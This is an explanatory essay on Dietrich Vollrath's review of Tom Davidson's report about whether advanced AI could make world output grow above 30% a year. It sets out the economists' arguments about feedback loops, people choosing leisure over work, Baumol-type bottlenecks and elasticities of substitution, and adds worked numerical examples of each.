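# Dietrich Vollrath's review of Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive economic growth

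## Davidson's report, Vollrath's background and the dispute over the default forecast

In June 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, published a report on whether artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. He concluded that this could plausibly happen before 2100. Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, reviewed the report and disagreed. He put the chance of AI setting off explosive growth in productivity at about 20%, but the chance of explosive growth in output near zero. Economists still disagree widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no convergence between forecasts that AI will add less than 2% to US output over a decade and forecasts of world growth above 30% every year.

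Gross world product (GWP) is the world economy's total annual output, adjusted for inflation. It equals world population times average income. Productivity is output per unit of input, where the inputs are labor and capital, such as machines, buildings and software. A bakery that gets twice as many loaves from the same staff and ovens has doubled its productivity, but its total output also depends on how long it runs the ovens. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above 30% a year. GWP has grown about 3% a year since 1900, a rate that doubles the economy in a little over 23 years. At 30%, the economy doubles in about two years and eight months and grows to roughly 700 times its starting size in 25 years.

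### The broken loop

Davidson's main argument begins with the fact that people produce ideas and, for most of history, new ideas allowed the population to grow. A better farming technique produced more food, which supported a larger population, which came up with the next technique sooner. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a shorter post for general readers, Davidson (2021) supposes that every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to find its first hundred ideas, then 1,000 years for the next hundred and 300 for the hundred after that.

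The argument that growth should accelerate instead of settling at a steady pace rests on what economists call returns to scale. If every factory and every worker were duplicated, output would double without any new knowledge, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If knowledge doubled as well, output would more than double. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that they grow when people produce more output and reinvest it. Davidson's simplest illustration has a single input, capital K, with output Y = K^a and a fixed share s of output going into new capital. Ignoring wear and tear, capital grows at the rate s × K^(a−1). As capital accumulates, this rate falls if a is below 1 and rises without limit if a is above 1. With a = 1.5, for example, quadrupling the capital stock doubles the growth rate.

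On this account, labor, capital and knowledge were all accumulable until about 1880. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. More output still made people richer but no longer increased the population, which ended the feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant 2% a year, as one would expect from the theory.

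AI could close the loop again. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that do any job a human can do, for less money. Total labor would then be human labor plus robot labor, and companies could use output to build robots like any other machine. More ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI workers, and those workers would find more ideas. Ideas get harder to find, which slows the loop but does not stop it in the models he examined with realistic values.

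Davidson gives two supporting arguments. The first is that growth models designed to fit the twentieth century's non-explosive growth typically produce explosive growth once capital can replace labor. Today a ten-billionth laptop would be nearly worthless because no one would be free to use it, but AI workers would remove that limit. The second is that economists only partly understand why growth has sped up before, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration.

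The historical evidence is the weaker part of the case, as Davidson acknowledges. The figures for ancient output are poor, and most papers on very long-run growth describe a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which would give the loop a smaller role. In support of the loop, he cites Michael Kremer's work on five regions that were cut off from one another for millennia. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. However, five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

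### The odds

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He multiplied a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance above one third that explosive growth follows if it does. These figures are lower bounds, and his central estimate for explosive growth is about 30% in an appendix and around 25% in the shorter post.

Davidson explains in an appendix how he reaches 30%. He starts with the chance of developing a "virtual worker", an AI able to do anything a top-quality human could do working remotely, by 2080, which would leave time for growth to build up. He puts this at about 45%, using a weighted average in which a colleague's forecast of affordable computing power counts for 70%. He then assigns 80% to such AI having a strong tendency to cause explosive growth and 75% to no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, which multiply to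 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point, and he rounds the total to 30%. The appendix also defines explosive growth slightly differently, as GWP per person growing above 30% a year for more than ten years.

Davidson doesn't mean these figures to be precise, and writes that on another day he might say 15% or 60%. In his questionnaire, he asked Vollrath for a probability assuming that AI can already replace humans in every task, so the two disagree about the 60% conditional estimate, not about when the technology will arrive. By his own account, Davidson had done very little research on the half of that estimate that concerns bottlenecks.

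### A reviewer who thinks slow growth is good news

Vollrath had already studied why rich economies slow down before he reviewed the report. He has taught at Houston since 2005 and is co-author, with Charles I. Jones, of a standard textbook on economic growth. *Fully Grown* (Vollrath 2019) seeks to explain why growth in US output per person fell from an average of 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1.00% in the first two decades of the twenty-first.

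Clancy's essay on the book, *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, lists how Vollrath divides up the missing 1.25 percentage points. Slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers and their hours, skills and experience, accounts for 0.80. The shift of spending from goods to services accounts for 0.20, less movement of workers and firms to more productive uses for 0.15, and less geographic mobility for 0.10. The first two make up 80% of the total, and neither requires inventors to have run out of ideas.

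Both also follow from things most people wanted. The largest part of the human capital decline is a fall in workers per head of population, which resulted from smaller families. In an article summarizing the book, Vollrath attributes smaller families to rising wages, contraception, and the opening of colleges and professions to women. Services grew because factories became so good at making clothes, furniture and computers that households had money left over for education, healthcare and travel. Productivity rises more slowly in services, so average productivity growth slowed. Vollrath asks readers what they would give up to return to 4% growth. Destroying half the country's cars, couches and houses would achieve it temporarily, because everyone would rush to replace them. Abolishing contraception might also achieve it, but only after twenty years.

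The fall in mobility fits the story less well. Vollrath allows that part of it may come from zoning rules that make housing too expensive in the most productive cities, which is clearly a failure. But zoning accounts for only a small part of an effect that is itself small.

Two of the book's ideas matter for the review. The first is that technological progress can be fast while productivity growth is slow. The second is that people's choices help determine the growth rate, so a society may get richer and then sensibly choose to grow more slowly. Davidson cited the book in his report as one reason to expect slower growth without advanced AI.

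### The review

The review consists of Vollrath's written answers to a set of questions, followed by emails between him and Davidson, which Davidson sorted by topic. The questions covered Vollrath's general impressions, any considerations the report had missed, its main arguments, the conditional probability mentioned above, the report's framing, and one technical claim about growth models.

The emails label the two correspondents only "Author" and "Reviewer". The attribution to Vollrath comes from an appendix in an archived copy of Open Philanthropy's report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which lists him among eight reviewers and links to the emails. According to the appendix, he and three other reviewers read the final version of the report, though Davidson changed the abstract after reading Vollrath's comments.

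### Which forecast has to justify itself

Those comments were about the burden of proof. Vollrath read the report as treating continued acceleration as its null hypothesis, on the reasoning that growth rates have risen century by century and should rise again unless something prevents it. He would have started from the world's growth rate since about 1850, 1–4% a year, and left it to Davidson to show how explosive growth could happen. Theories of growth have their faults, he wrote, but they rest on plausible mechanisms, and it is very hard to make them produce explosive growth, whereas the extrapolation has no theory behind it.

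He used his daughter as an illustration. She tripled in weight in her first year, a growth rate of 200%. If she weighed seven pounds at birth, tripling every year would have brought her to about 2.7 billion pounds by age 18. She actually weighed barely over 100 pounds at 18, which from seven pounds is average growth of about 16% a year. Anyone who knew some biology would have predicted the slowdown, even though the biology depends on hormone levels working "just so".

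The child example is a good argument against trusting curves but a weaker defense of Vollrath's own baseline, because it extrapolates a constant growth rate, as does a forecast of 1–4% forever. In the historical series that impressed Davidson, the growth rate itself rises, from 0.03% around 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. A child whose growth rate had been rising for years would be a stranger case, and her parents would want to know the cause before making a forecast. Elsewhere in the review, Vollrath comes close to granting that his baseline also needs defending. He notes that a forecaster in 1750 would have predicted roughly zero growth from the record, so Vollrath himself is not entitled to project 1–4% without some justification either. But he denies that past surprises are an argument *for* explosive growth.

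Davidson replied that he had never meant acceleration to be the default. He had wanted to contrast two empirical defaults, the steady growth of the last 150 years and the rising growth of the last 10,000, and he suspected that the abstract had given the wrong impression. Vollrath answered that as he read he had kept getting the sense that high growth was the null hypothesis, though he did not think the framing was over the top. He suggested opening with the familiar 2% annual growth in developed countries and then asking whether AI might remove the limits assumed in ordinary models.

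The published abstract does put the two trends side by side in its second sentence. In the body of the report, Davidson calls them the "standard story" and the "explosive growth story" and gives the first more weight for the near future. He concludes that the raw data alone don't justify either confidently expecting explosive growth or ruling it out. Vollrath's impression is still understandable given the report's purpose. Open Philanthropy already had a draft forecast by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, with about an 80% probability that AI would drive growth of 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson's job was to find out whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such a forecast. A report with that purpose is likely to spend much of its length answering objections to fast growth, and readers will tend to treat a forecast that withstands those objections as the default.

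Another reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones, challenged the historical precedent more directly. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so a further tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. Jones replied that this ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. Whichever figure is used, growth rose by only about three percentage points, and nothing close to a 30-point rise has ever happened. Davidson agreed that this made him less inclined to rely on the argument. He kept a weaker version, in which an economist in 1600 uses Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth as absurd and turns out to be wrong.

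The historical record seems to be enough reason not to dismiss explosive growth out of hand, but not much more. The case has to rest on the mechanism, as Vollrath wanted. He and Davidson also disagree less about the baseline than it appears from their emails. Davidson thinks growth in income per person will most likely fall below 1.5% a year if advanced AI does not arrive.

### The knife-edge

That forecast of a slowdown rests on a technical point that Vollrath also questioned. A growth model has a knife-edge when it produces steady growth only if some number in it has one exact value. In several early models of how research drives growth, a parameter p describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is steady if p = 1, falls toward zero if p = 0.9, and rises without limit if p = 1.1. There is no reason for p to be exactly 1. Davidson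 quotes Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, who said of a related model that only someone who could "believe in the tooth fairy" would count on such luck.

Semi-endogenous models, which Vollrath's co-author Jones developed, let p be anything below 1, so that ideas get harder to find. If R is the number of researchers and A the level of technology, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^m / A^(1−p), where m allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which gives

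growth of technology = m × (growth of researchers) / (1 − p).

Steady progress therefore requires the research force to grow at a steady rate. Davidson called this the models' own knife-edge, though a much less troubling one, since population grew roughly exponentially in the twentieth century. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal in the twenty-first, and under the formula progress would slow in proportion.

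Vollrath objected to the label. He agreed that the early models had the problem but doubted that anyone still builds on them. The semi-endogenous models don't require any hidden parameter to be "just so". They link productivity growth to the number of people doing research, and that link holds whether or not the number grows exponentially. A falling population growth rate should lower productivity growth, and economists have seen this so far.

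Davidson and Vollrath largely agree on the substance. Davidson gave these models about 75% of his credence as the explanation for recent growth, and he derives the same slowdown that Vollrath describes. Vollrath is right that a condition on population, which can be checked with a census, is different in kind from a condition on an unobservable parameter. Davidson can still use the term for his purpose, because his argument requires only that steady growth depends on something that is about to change. They did not return to the subject in their emails. Both also saw that AI could enter the formula, because it counts researchers without requiring them to be human.

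## Why faster productivity growth might not raise output

### What Vollrath grants

Vollrath thought Davidson's best argument for explosive growth was that AI researchers would remove the limit that a slowly growing human research force places on new ideas. If the number of AI researchers grew 20% a year, compared with perhaps 2% for human researchers, productivity growth should rise about tenfold. He expected this to hold even if ideas kept getting harder to find.

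The factor of ten is consistent with the semi-endogenous formula. If duplicated research is ignored, steady productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by 1 − φ, where φ is Davidson's symbol for p. He takes his main estimate of φ, −2.1, from work by Bloom and colleagues on 80 years of US data. Research growth of 2% a year then produces productivity growth of 2 / 3.1, or about 0.65%, and research growth of 20% produces about 6.5%. That is ten times faster, but productivity growth of 30% would require research effort to more than double every year. Productivity growth would also rise slowly, taking about 11 years of 20% research growth to go from 0.65% to 3.2%.

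Davidson's case therefore needs research effort to accelerate. In his models it does, through the feedback loop between output and AI workers. He also notes that φ differs between fields, citing estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. Progress in those two fields makes AI researchers cheaper. With φ at 0.8, research growth of 20% would give productivity growth of 100% in computer hardware.

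The value of −2.1 for φ is also open to challenge. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues using more than four decades of data from US firms. They found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to, and that ideas have not become harder to turn into firm growth. These results don't convert directly into a value of φ, which concerns the productivity of the whole economy. But the formula is sensitive to φ. If φ were zero, Vollrath's 20% research growth would give 20% productivity growth.

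His tenfold figure also assumes that AI can do the whole job of research. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated what happens if it can do only part. Clancy imagined machines taking over half the tasks that invention requires. If the displaced researchers retrain and join the others, the remaining tasks take half as long, so the pace of progress only doubles, however fast the machines are. Besiroglu replied that adding more digital workers could offset much of this limit. He estimated that with 75% of the economy's tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and it is easy to increase the number of chips.

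### Two probabilities

Davidson set that difficulty aside by asking about AI that can replace humans in every task. On that assumption, Vollrath put the chance of explosive productivity growth at "probably like 20%" and the chance of explosive growth in GWP at "Like 0% low". His productivity estimate is low partly because he thinks people overestimate how many things AI could improve. AI might invent a lighter material for airplanes, but it is hard to see how it would improve a massage. He explained his GWP estimate with the economist Alex Tabarrok's line that "The growth rate in heaven is zero."

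The second figure is a very strong claim given the first. If productivity growth has a 20% chance of exploding and output growth has a chance below 1%, something must hold output back in at least 95% of the cases where productivity growth explodes. Clancy, who is also skeptical, gave explosive output growth a 10–20% chance, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range. Besiroglu gave it 65%. They defined explosive growth slightly differently, as growth at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade.

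Vollrath separates productivity growth from output growth because output also depends on how much labor and capital people choose to supply. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, US productivity jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2009 because labor inputs fell faster than output. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, productivity and output rose together, and output grew about 5% a year. But people who lost their jobs in 2009 had not chosen leisure, whereas Vollrath has in mind a society so productive that its members would rather do something other than work.

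### Retiring at 35

Vollrath asks what a worker would do if productivity rose 30% a year and a third of the gain reached wages. Pay would rise 10% a year and double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn 3.8 times as much at 35, even without a promotion, and would have had 14 years to invest some of their pay. He sees no reason this person could not retire. Another might work 15 hours a week, or work one year and go backpacking in Tibet the next.

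A worker who lived on her starting wage and saved every raise would have put away 14 years' worth of that wage by age 35. If the savings earned 10% a year, they would come to about 20 years' worth, and the returns alone would pay her twice her starting wage. Plenty of people might be content to retire on that, even while their friends who kept working earned nearly four times the starting wage and got another 10% raise every year.

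A worker who retires early by saving half of her income reduces the supply of labor, but her savings pay for machines, buildings and software, which adds to capital. This is a problem for Vollrath's argument, which requires both labor and capital to fall.

The idea also requires inputs to fall by the right amount. Vollrath writes that if productivity rises 30% and inputs fall 30%, GWP will not change, but it would shrink by 9%, since 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Inputs would have to fall 23% to keep output level, because 1 / 1.3 is about 0.77. This slip does no harm to the idea, but inputs would have to fall another 23% every year for as long as productivity kept growing at that pace. A 40-hour week would shrink to 11 hours after five years and to about three after ten. Retiring at 35 instead of 65 would remove about two thirds of a working life, and 30% annual productivity growth would make up for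 that in a little over four years.

A partial offset could still matter because Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year. If productivity grew 35% a year, a fall in inputs of only about 4% a year would keep output growth below that. Vollrath could then be right that growth is not "explosive", although 29% annual growth would not match the outcome he calls heaven.

### How much less people work as they get richer

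Vollrath's evidence is that people in rich countries work much less than their grandparents did, a trend that also contributes to the growth slowdown he describes in *Fully Grown*. This is true, but the effect on output depends on how much hours fall as productivity rises. Average weekly hours in the United States fell from 39 in 1965 to 34 in 2017, or about 0.26% a year. If output per hour grew about 2% a year over that period, hours fell by roughly 0.13% for each 1% gain in productivity.

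The result is similar over a longer period. At 2% a year for 150 years, income per person rises nearly twentyfold. If weekly hours halve in that time and the share of people who work stays the same, output per hour rises almost fortyfold, so hours fall by only about 0.19% for each 1% rise in output per hour.

Hours worked would have to fall about 1% for each 1% rise in productivity to cancel the gain in output. This would happen if people aimed for a fixed income and stopped working when they reached it. Most people so far have taken some of each raise as free time and spent the larger part. Higher pay lets people work less and still buy as much, but it also means they give up more purchases for each hour they don't work. If hours fall 0.13–0.19% for each 1% rise in productivity, productivity growth of 30% a year would still raise output by 24–26% a year. Productivity would have to grow about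 35–38% a year for output to grow 30%.

These rough figures could understate Vollrath's case. Weekly hours miss longer schooling and earlier retirement. The figures also come from a period when incomes took 35 years to double, and people might cut their work more sharply if incomes doubled every seven years, or once they have most of what they want. But to cancel output growth, the cut would need to be five to eight times larger than in the past, and stay that large year after year. The historical record suggests that people working less would slow output growth, but it gives little reason to expect that growth to stop.

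### Robots don't retire

Davidson also objected in the emails that if AI automated most production of goods as well as research, people could work fewer hours without reducing the inputs to production. The gap between productivity growth and output growth would then shrink.

Vollrath at first took Davidson to mean an economy that had shed nearly all its inputs, so that output equaled productivity, Y = A. He accepted this in principle but thought it implausible for the next 50 to 100 years, because people would shed capital much more slowly than labor. Davidson explained that he meant robots would replace workers while capital remained, so that output would be productivity times capital, Y = AK. Vollrath replied that this was "probably eventually right".

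That is a large concession, because Vollrath had given his near-zero odds on the assumption that AI can replace humans in every task, and human working hours matter least in that case. If a 35-year-old stops working to go to Tibet, robots can keep producing. The leisure argument is strongest during a transition, while production still needs people.

The Y = AK economy also weakens the link between Vollrath's two probabilities, because its output can grow explosively without any productivity growth. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate s × A − δ. Davidson points out that this rate could be very high even after technology had reached its physical limits. Vollrath had suggested something similar when he referred Davidson to older work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, which showed that output per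 person can keep growing through capital accumulation alone if capital substitutes for labor readily enough.

Y = AK assumes that doubling the machines doubles output, but land, energy and minerals might not keep up. A more cautious version is Y = A × K^α, with α below 1. Suppose output rises 1%, and people respond by increasing both capital and research effort by 1%. The extra capital adds α% to output. With φ at −2.1, the extra research eventually adds about 0.32%. If the two together exceed 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last, so growth accelerates whenever α is above 0.68. Advocates of explosive growth have also used this threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* disputes it because it relies on new knowledge fully making up for the diminishing returns to capital.

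### Who would want the machines

Vollrath replied that people might choose to stop accumulating capital, and did not pursue the question of its returns. He asked: "How many robot servants can one family use?" Davidson asked whether the argument was now about demand, meaning that people could have 30% growth without working but might prefer less capital and slower growth. Vollrath agreed, adding that he meant people's preferences for things, not "aggregate demand" as economists use the term when discussing recessions.

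The formula s × A − δ shows how strongly growth depends on the saving rate, s. Suppose each unit of capital produces 1.75 units of output a year and 5% of capital wears out annually. If people invest 20% of output, the economy grows 30% a year. If they invest 10%, it grows 12.5%, and at just under 3% it stops growing. Growth could therefore stop without any technical obstacle if people decided to enjoy what they have instead of investing for more.

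If productivity keeps rising, though, stopping investment won't hold output level. Suppose productivity (A) rises 30% in a year with no investment. Capital shrinks by 5%, but output still rises by 23.5%. To hold output level, owners would have to leave about a fifth of their remaining machines idle, and more the year after. They would do so only if nobody wanted what the machines could make.

People also differ in how much they want to save. Suppose the owners of 90% of the world's capital hold their stock constant while the owners of the other 10% let theirs grow 30% a year. After nine years the second group owns more than half of the total, and after 20 years the total is growing at over 28% a year. Davidson argues similarly that one group that doesn't insist on human carers or priests could grow explosively and eventually raise GWP growth. Vollrath's argument therefore succeeds only if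 nearly everyone wants less capital or governments restrain those who don't.

The distribution of income might support Vollrath's argument. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* considers an economy in which automation shifts wealth from workers, who spend most of their income, to owners of capital, who already have most of what they want. But in a Y = AK economy, saving instead of spending speeds up growth, and it becomes a problem only when there is nothing worth building.

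### The farmland example

Vollrath returned to the subject in July 2023 with a post on his *Economic Growth Blog*, written in response to the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. The post was titled "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" and subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." It was still the blog's newest post in 2025.

Vollrath also gives an example that involves land instead of labor. Farmers can already buy a machine that uses AI to identify weeds and kills them with a laser. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, farmers might well grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land, because the world already produces enough to feed everyone. Agricultural output would not grow, and 90% of the farmland would be free for other uses. Vollrath thinks this would be an amazing result and an environmental triumph, even though it would produce no economic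 growth.

Farming has not followed this path so far. According to the OECD, inflation-adjusted US agricultural output nearly tripled between 1949 and 2017, while the population a little more than doubled. But that is growth of only about 1.6% a year, and people can eat only so much, so a sudden tenfold gain in productivity might be used mostly to free up land.

The argument is harder to extend from one industry to the whole economy. Spare fields add little to GWP if they become forest, however much people value it, but GWP rises if people use the land for houses, factories or solar panels, even though food production does not. The same applies to any tractors and farm workers no longer needed. Total output stays flat only if people leave the freed resources unused or move them into work where productivity hardly improves.

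## How spending shifts toward products that improve slowly

Vollrath's other main objection concerns what people buy, and it would apply even if everyone kept working and investing as much as they do now. When productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, spending and work shift toward the slow ones, and overall growth slows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, though Vollrath doesn't use the name in his review. The drag of 0.20 percentage points from services in *Fully Grown* is an example.

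Vollrath starts by noting that one pair of shoes can replace another, but shoes can't replace a live concert, and most people want some of each. AI will speed up progress in some products more than in others, since he considers equal improvement across all products a "truly unbelievable assumption." The fast-improving products become cheaper relative to the rest. People buy more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so their share of total spending falls. Overall productivity growth is an average across products, weighted by their shares of spending, so the fastest-improving products count for less and less, and the average falls toward the growth rate of the slowest.

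### Vollrath's example with numbers added

How quickly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If product A becomes 1% cheaper relative to product B, buyers increase their purchases of A relative to B by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the products are complements and A's expenditure share falls. When σ is exactly 1, the shares never change. If people start by spending equally on both, and both prices start at 1, then

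spending on A / spending on B = (price of A / price of B)^(1−σ).

Vollrath supposes that productivity rises 50% a year in A and 10% in B, but he gives no elasticity or expenditure shares. If spending on the two starts out equal, the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and total inputs stay the same, growth weighted by spending begins at 30% a year. A's relative price falls about 27% a year, so after ten years A accounts for 17.5% of spending and growth has fallen to 17%. After twenty years A accounts for about 4%, and growth is about 12%.

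People would still become far richer while growth slowed. Output would rise about sevenfold in the first ten years and 25-fold in twenty. Vollrath is right that faster progress in A brings the slowdown sooner. If A improved 100% a year instead of 50%, growth after ten years would be about 14% instead of 17%, but output would already have risen more than ninefold instead of sevenfold. Growth slows sooner because people have already received more of the gains.

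### When one product never improves

Vollrath also mentions a harsher case, in which A improves 100% a year and B doesn't improve at all. Growth then falls toward zero and output approaches a ceiling. As A becomes almost free, nearly all labor and capital move into making B. If B started with a share s of spending, they can make 1/s times as much of it as before. Adding the benefit of unlimited A, total output can rise to at most

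s^(−1/(1−σ))

times its starting level. With equal starting shares and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 4. Output would reach 3.8 times its starting level within ten years and would then be growing only about 2% a year.

The ceiling varies so much with s and σ that the mechanism alone says little about how rich people could become:

| σ | B starts at 50% of spending | B starts at 20% | B starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
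| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 25 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 214 times | about 22,000 times |
| 0.9 | about 1,000 times | about 10 million times | about 10 trillion times |

Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by nearly 14. If σ is 0.5, a stagnant product would prevent this if it took half of all spending, but not if it took a fifth. If σ is 0.9, the economy could grow explosively for more than two decades before it reached its limit, even if the stagnant product took half of all spending.

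### How strongly people and firms resist substitution

Vollrath infers that σ is below 1 because manufacturing has shrunk as a share of output even though its productivity grows much faster than that of services. When refrigerators become cheap, people still buy just one and spend the savings on a vacation, surgery or a class. Benjamin Jones made the same point about farming in his review of Davidson's report. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent.

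Spending has shifted this way, but prices are only part of the cause. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services even if prices stay the same. This supports Vollrath's forecast of where spending will go, but it makes σ hard to estimate from the falling shares of farming and manufacturing.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for a related number, the elasticity between capital and labor in production. Charles Jones, who co-wrote a textbook with Vollrath, and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that firms can assign to either people or machines. They argue that these estimates are an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. They use 0.3. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the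 late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite the enormous growth in computing power.

A low elasticity between tasks doesn't determine how readily households would swap a massage for a video game. But if the elasticity between products were also between 0.3 and 0.7, an economy that spends half its money on a stagnant product would have a ceiling of about 3 to 10 times current output.

### Three ways out

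Vollrath lists three ways he might be wrong. One is that AI might bring fast progress to every product. If even the slowest-improving product improved 20% a year, the economy would tend toward 20% growth, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth but would double output in under four years.

Products might also be substitutes. If σ were 2 in the example with A and B, people would shift their spending toward A as it got cheaper, and growth would rise from 30% to about 48% over ten years. Davidson suggested military power as a possible case, because a country competing with rivals might spend more on weapons as they became cheaper to produce. Vollrath agreed that this would count in favor of fast growth.

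Finally, AI might invent new kinds of product. Vollrath thought spending on them could keep growth high "at least for a while". But a new product can slow measured growth. Suppose everything people buy is improving 30% a year, and then something new attracts half of their spending but improves only 2% a year. Growth weighted by spending drops to 16%, even though people switched because they preferred the new product. The economist Philip Trammell has used a similar example, in which a newly available good produces a slowdown much like Baumol's. He accepts that this slowdown is the same as Baumol's if the new good was always possible but too expensive for anyone to buy. New products therefore keep growth high only if they go on improving quickly, or if others keep arriving and statisticians count the benefit of each one.

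### What full automation changes

Davidson had considered bottlenecks in his report. He argued that past automation always left some tasks to people, and those tasks held back the rest, but that AI that could do everything would leave no such tasks. Vollrath gave his near-zero odds for that case, so Davidson's argument applies directly to them.

The reply leaves the Baumol effect in place. Even if machines did all the work, farming robots might improve much faster than massage robots, and spending would still drift toward massages. But people could get more massages by building more massage robots, even if the robots didn't improve. In the Y = AK economy, output can keep growing explosively this way even if productivity stops rising.

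The ceilings in the table apply only when total inputs are fixed. Full automation would let inputs multiply, so output could pass any of those ceilings. Vollrath's argument holds only if people stop wanting more or some important product needs an input that machines can't supply, such as land or a human provider whom customers insist on.

### Weak links

Most of the later work on bottlenecks deals with the period before full automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) had already described growth as limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti call such activities weak links. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited, because production also needs the other tasks.

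They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at certain tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, or 2% if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up about a third of the economy. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3.

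These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if displaced workers did nothing else. The formula is (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)), where a is the automated share of the economy. If the people and equipment released from cognitive work were equally useful everywhere else, the output of the remaining tasks would rise by half and the total gain would be 78%. That figure is too high because programmers can't replace farmland or factories. But some would become nurses or electricians, so the true gain should be between the formula's result and 78%.

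The same calculation appears in Charles Jones's survey article for the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports the 19% gain but describes cognitive labor as 50% of economic inputs. The formula would give about 35% for a 50% share, so the 19% must refer to a share of one third. Jones's article compares AI with computers, which are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s but have not made their users 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a working-paper version of the article, gives as one reason that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion almost instantly.

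A one-off gain can't show whether growth would accelerate, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the simulation with two rates of progress. In the first, based on US business since 1950, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. In both, people become only 0.5% more productive each year at the tasks they still perform, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

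Under the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Under the computer-industry pattern, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, growth under this pattern accelerates without limit, and income in the equations becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% under either pattern.

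The simulation results partly support both Vollrath and Davidson. Weak links delay the explosion by decades, and a few permanent weak links prevent growth from staying high. But full automation leads to explosive growth in both simulations, and the remaining disagreement is about how long that takes. The simulations leave out satiation, so they don't test Vollrath's claim that people would stop wanting more.

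The slow historical scenario depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes; when it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1−σ)) / g,

where h is the yearly improvement in human work (0.5%), x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7% on the historical pattern) and g is output growth (3%). With σ at 0.3, Φ comes out just under 1. Even then growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long transition. With σ at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, Φ would be 1.3, and the economy would be on a slow path to an explosion. Since 0.5 is within the range of estimates they cite, the forecast that growth won't explode on historical trends is fragile. The figure for x is also uncertain, because they measured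 past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

Their work on the past is stronger evidence against Vollrath's view that products that improve slowly will keep improving slowly. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, US productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The Baumol effect would soon have limited the gains from better machines for tasks that were already automated. Growth continued because machines kept taking over tasks that people had been doing, so tasks that had been bottlenecks began to improve quickly.

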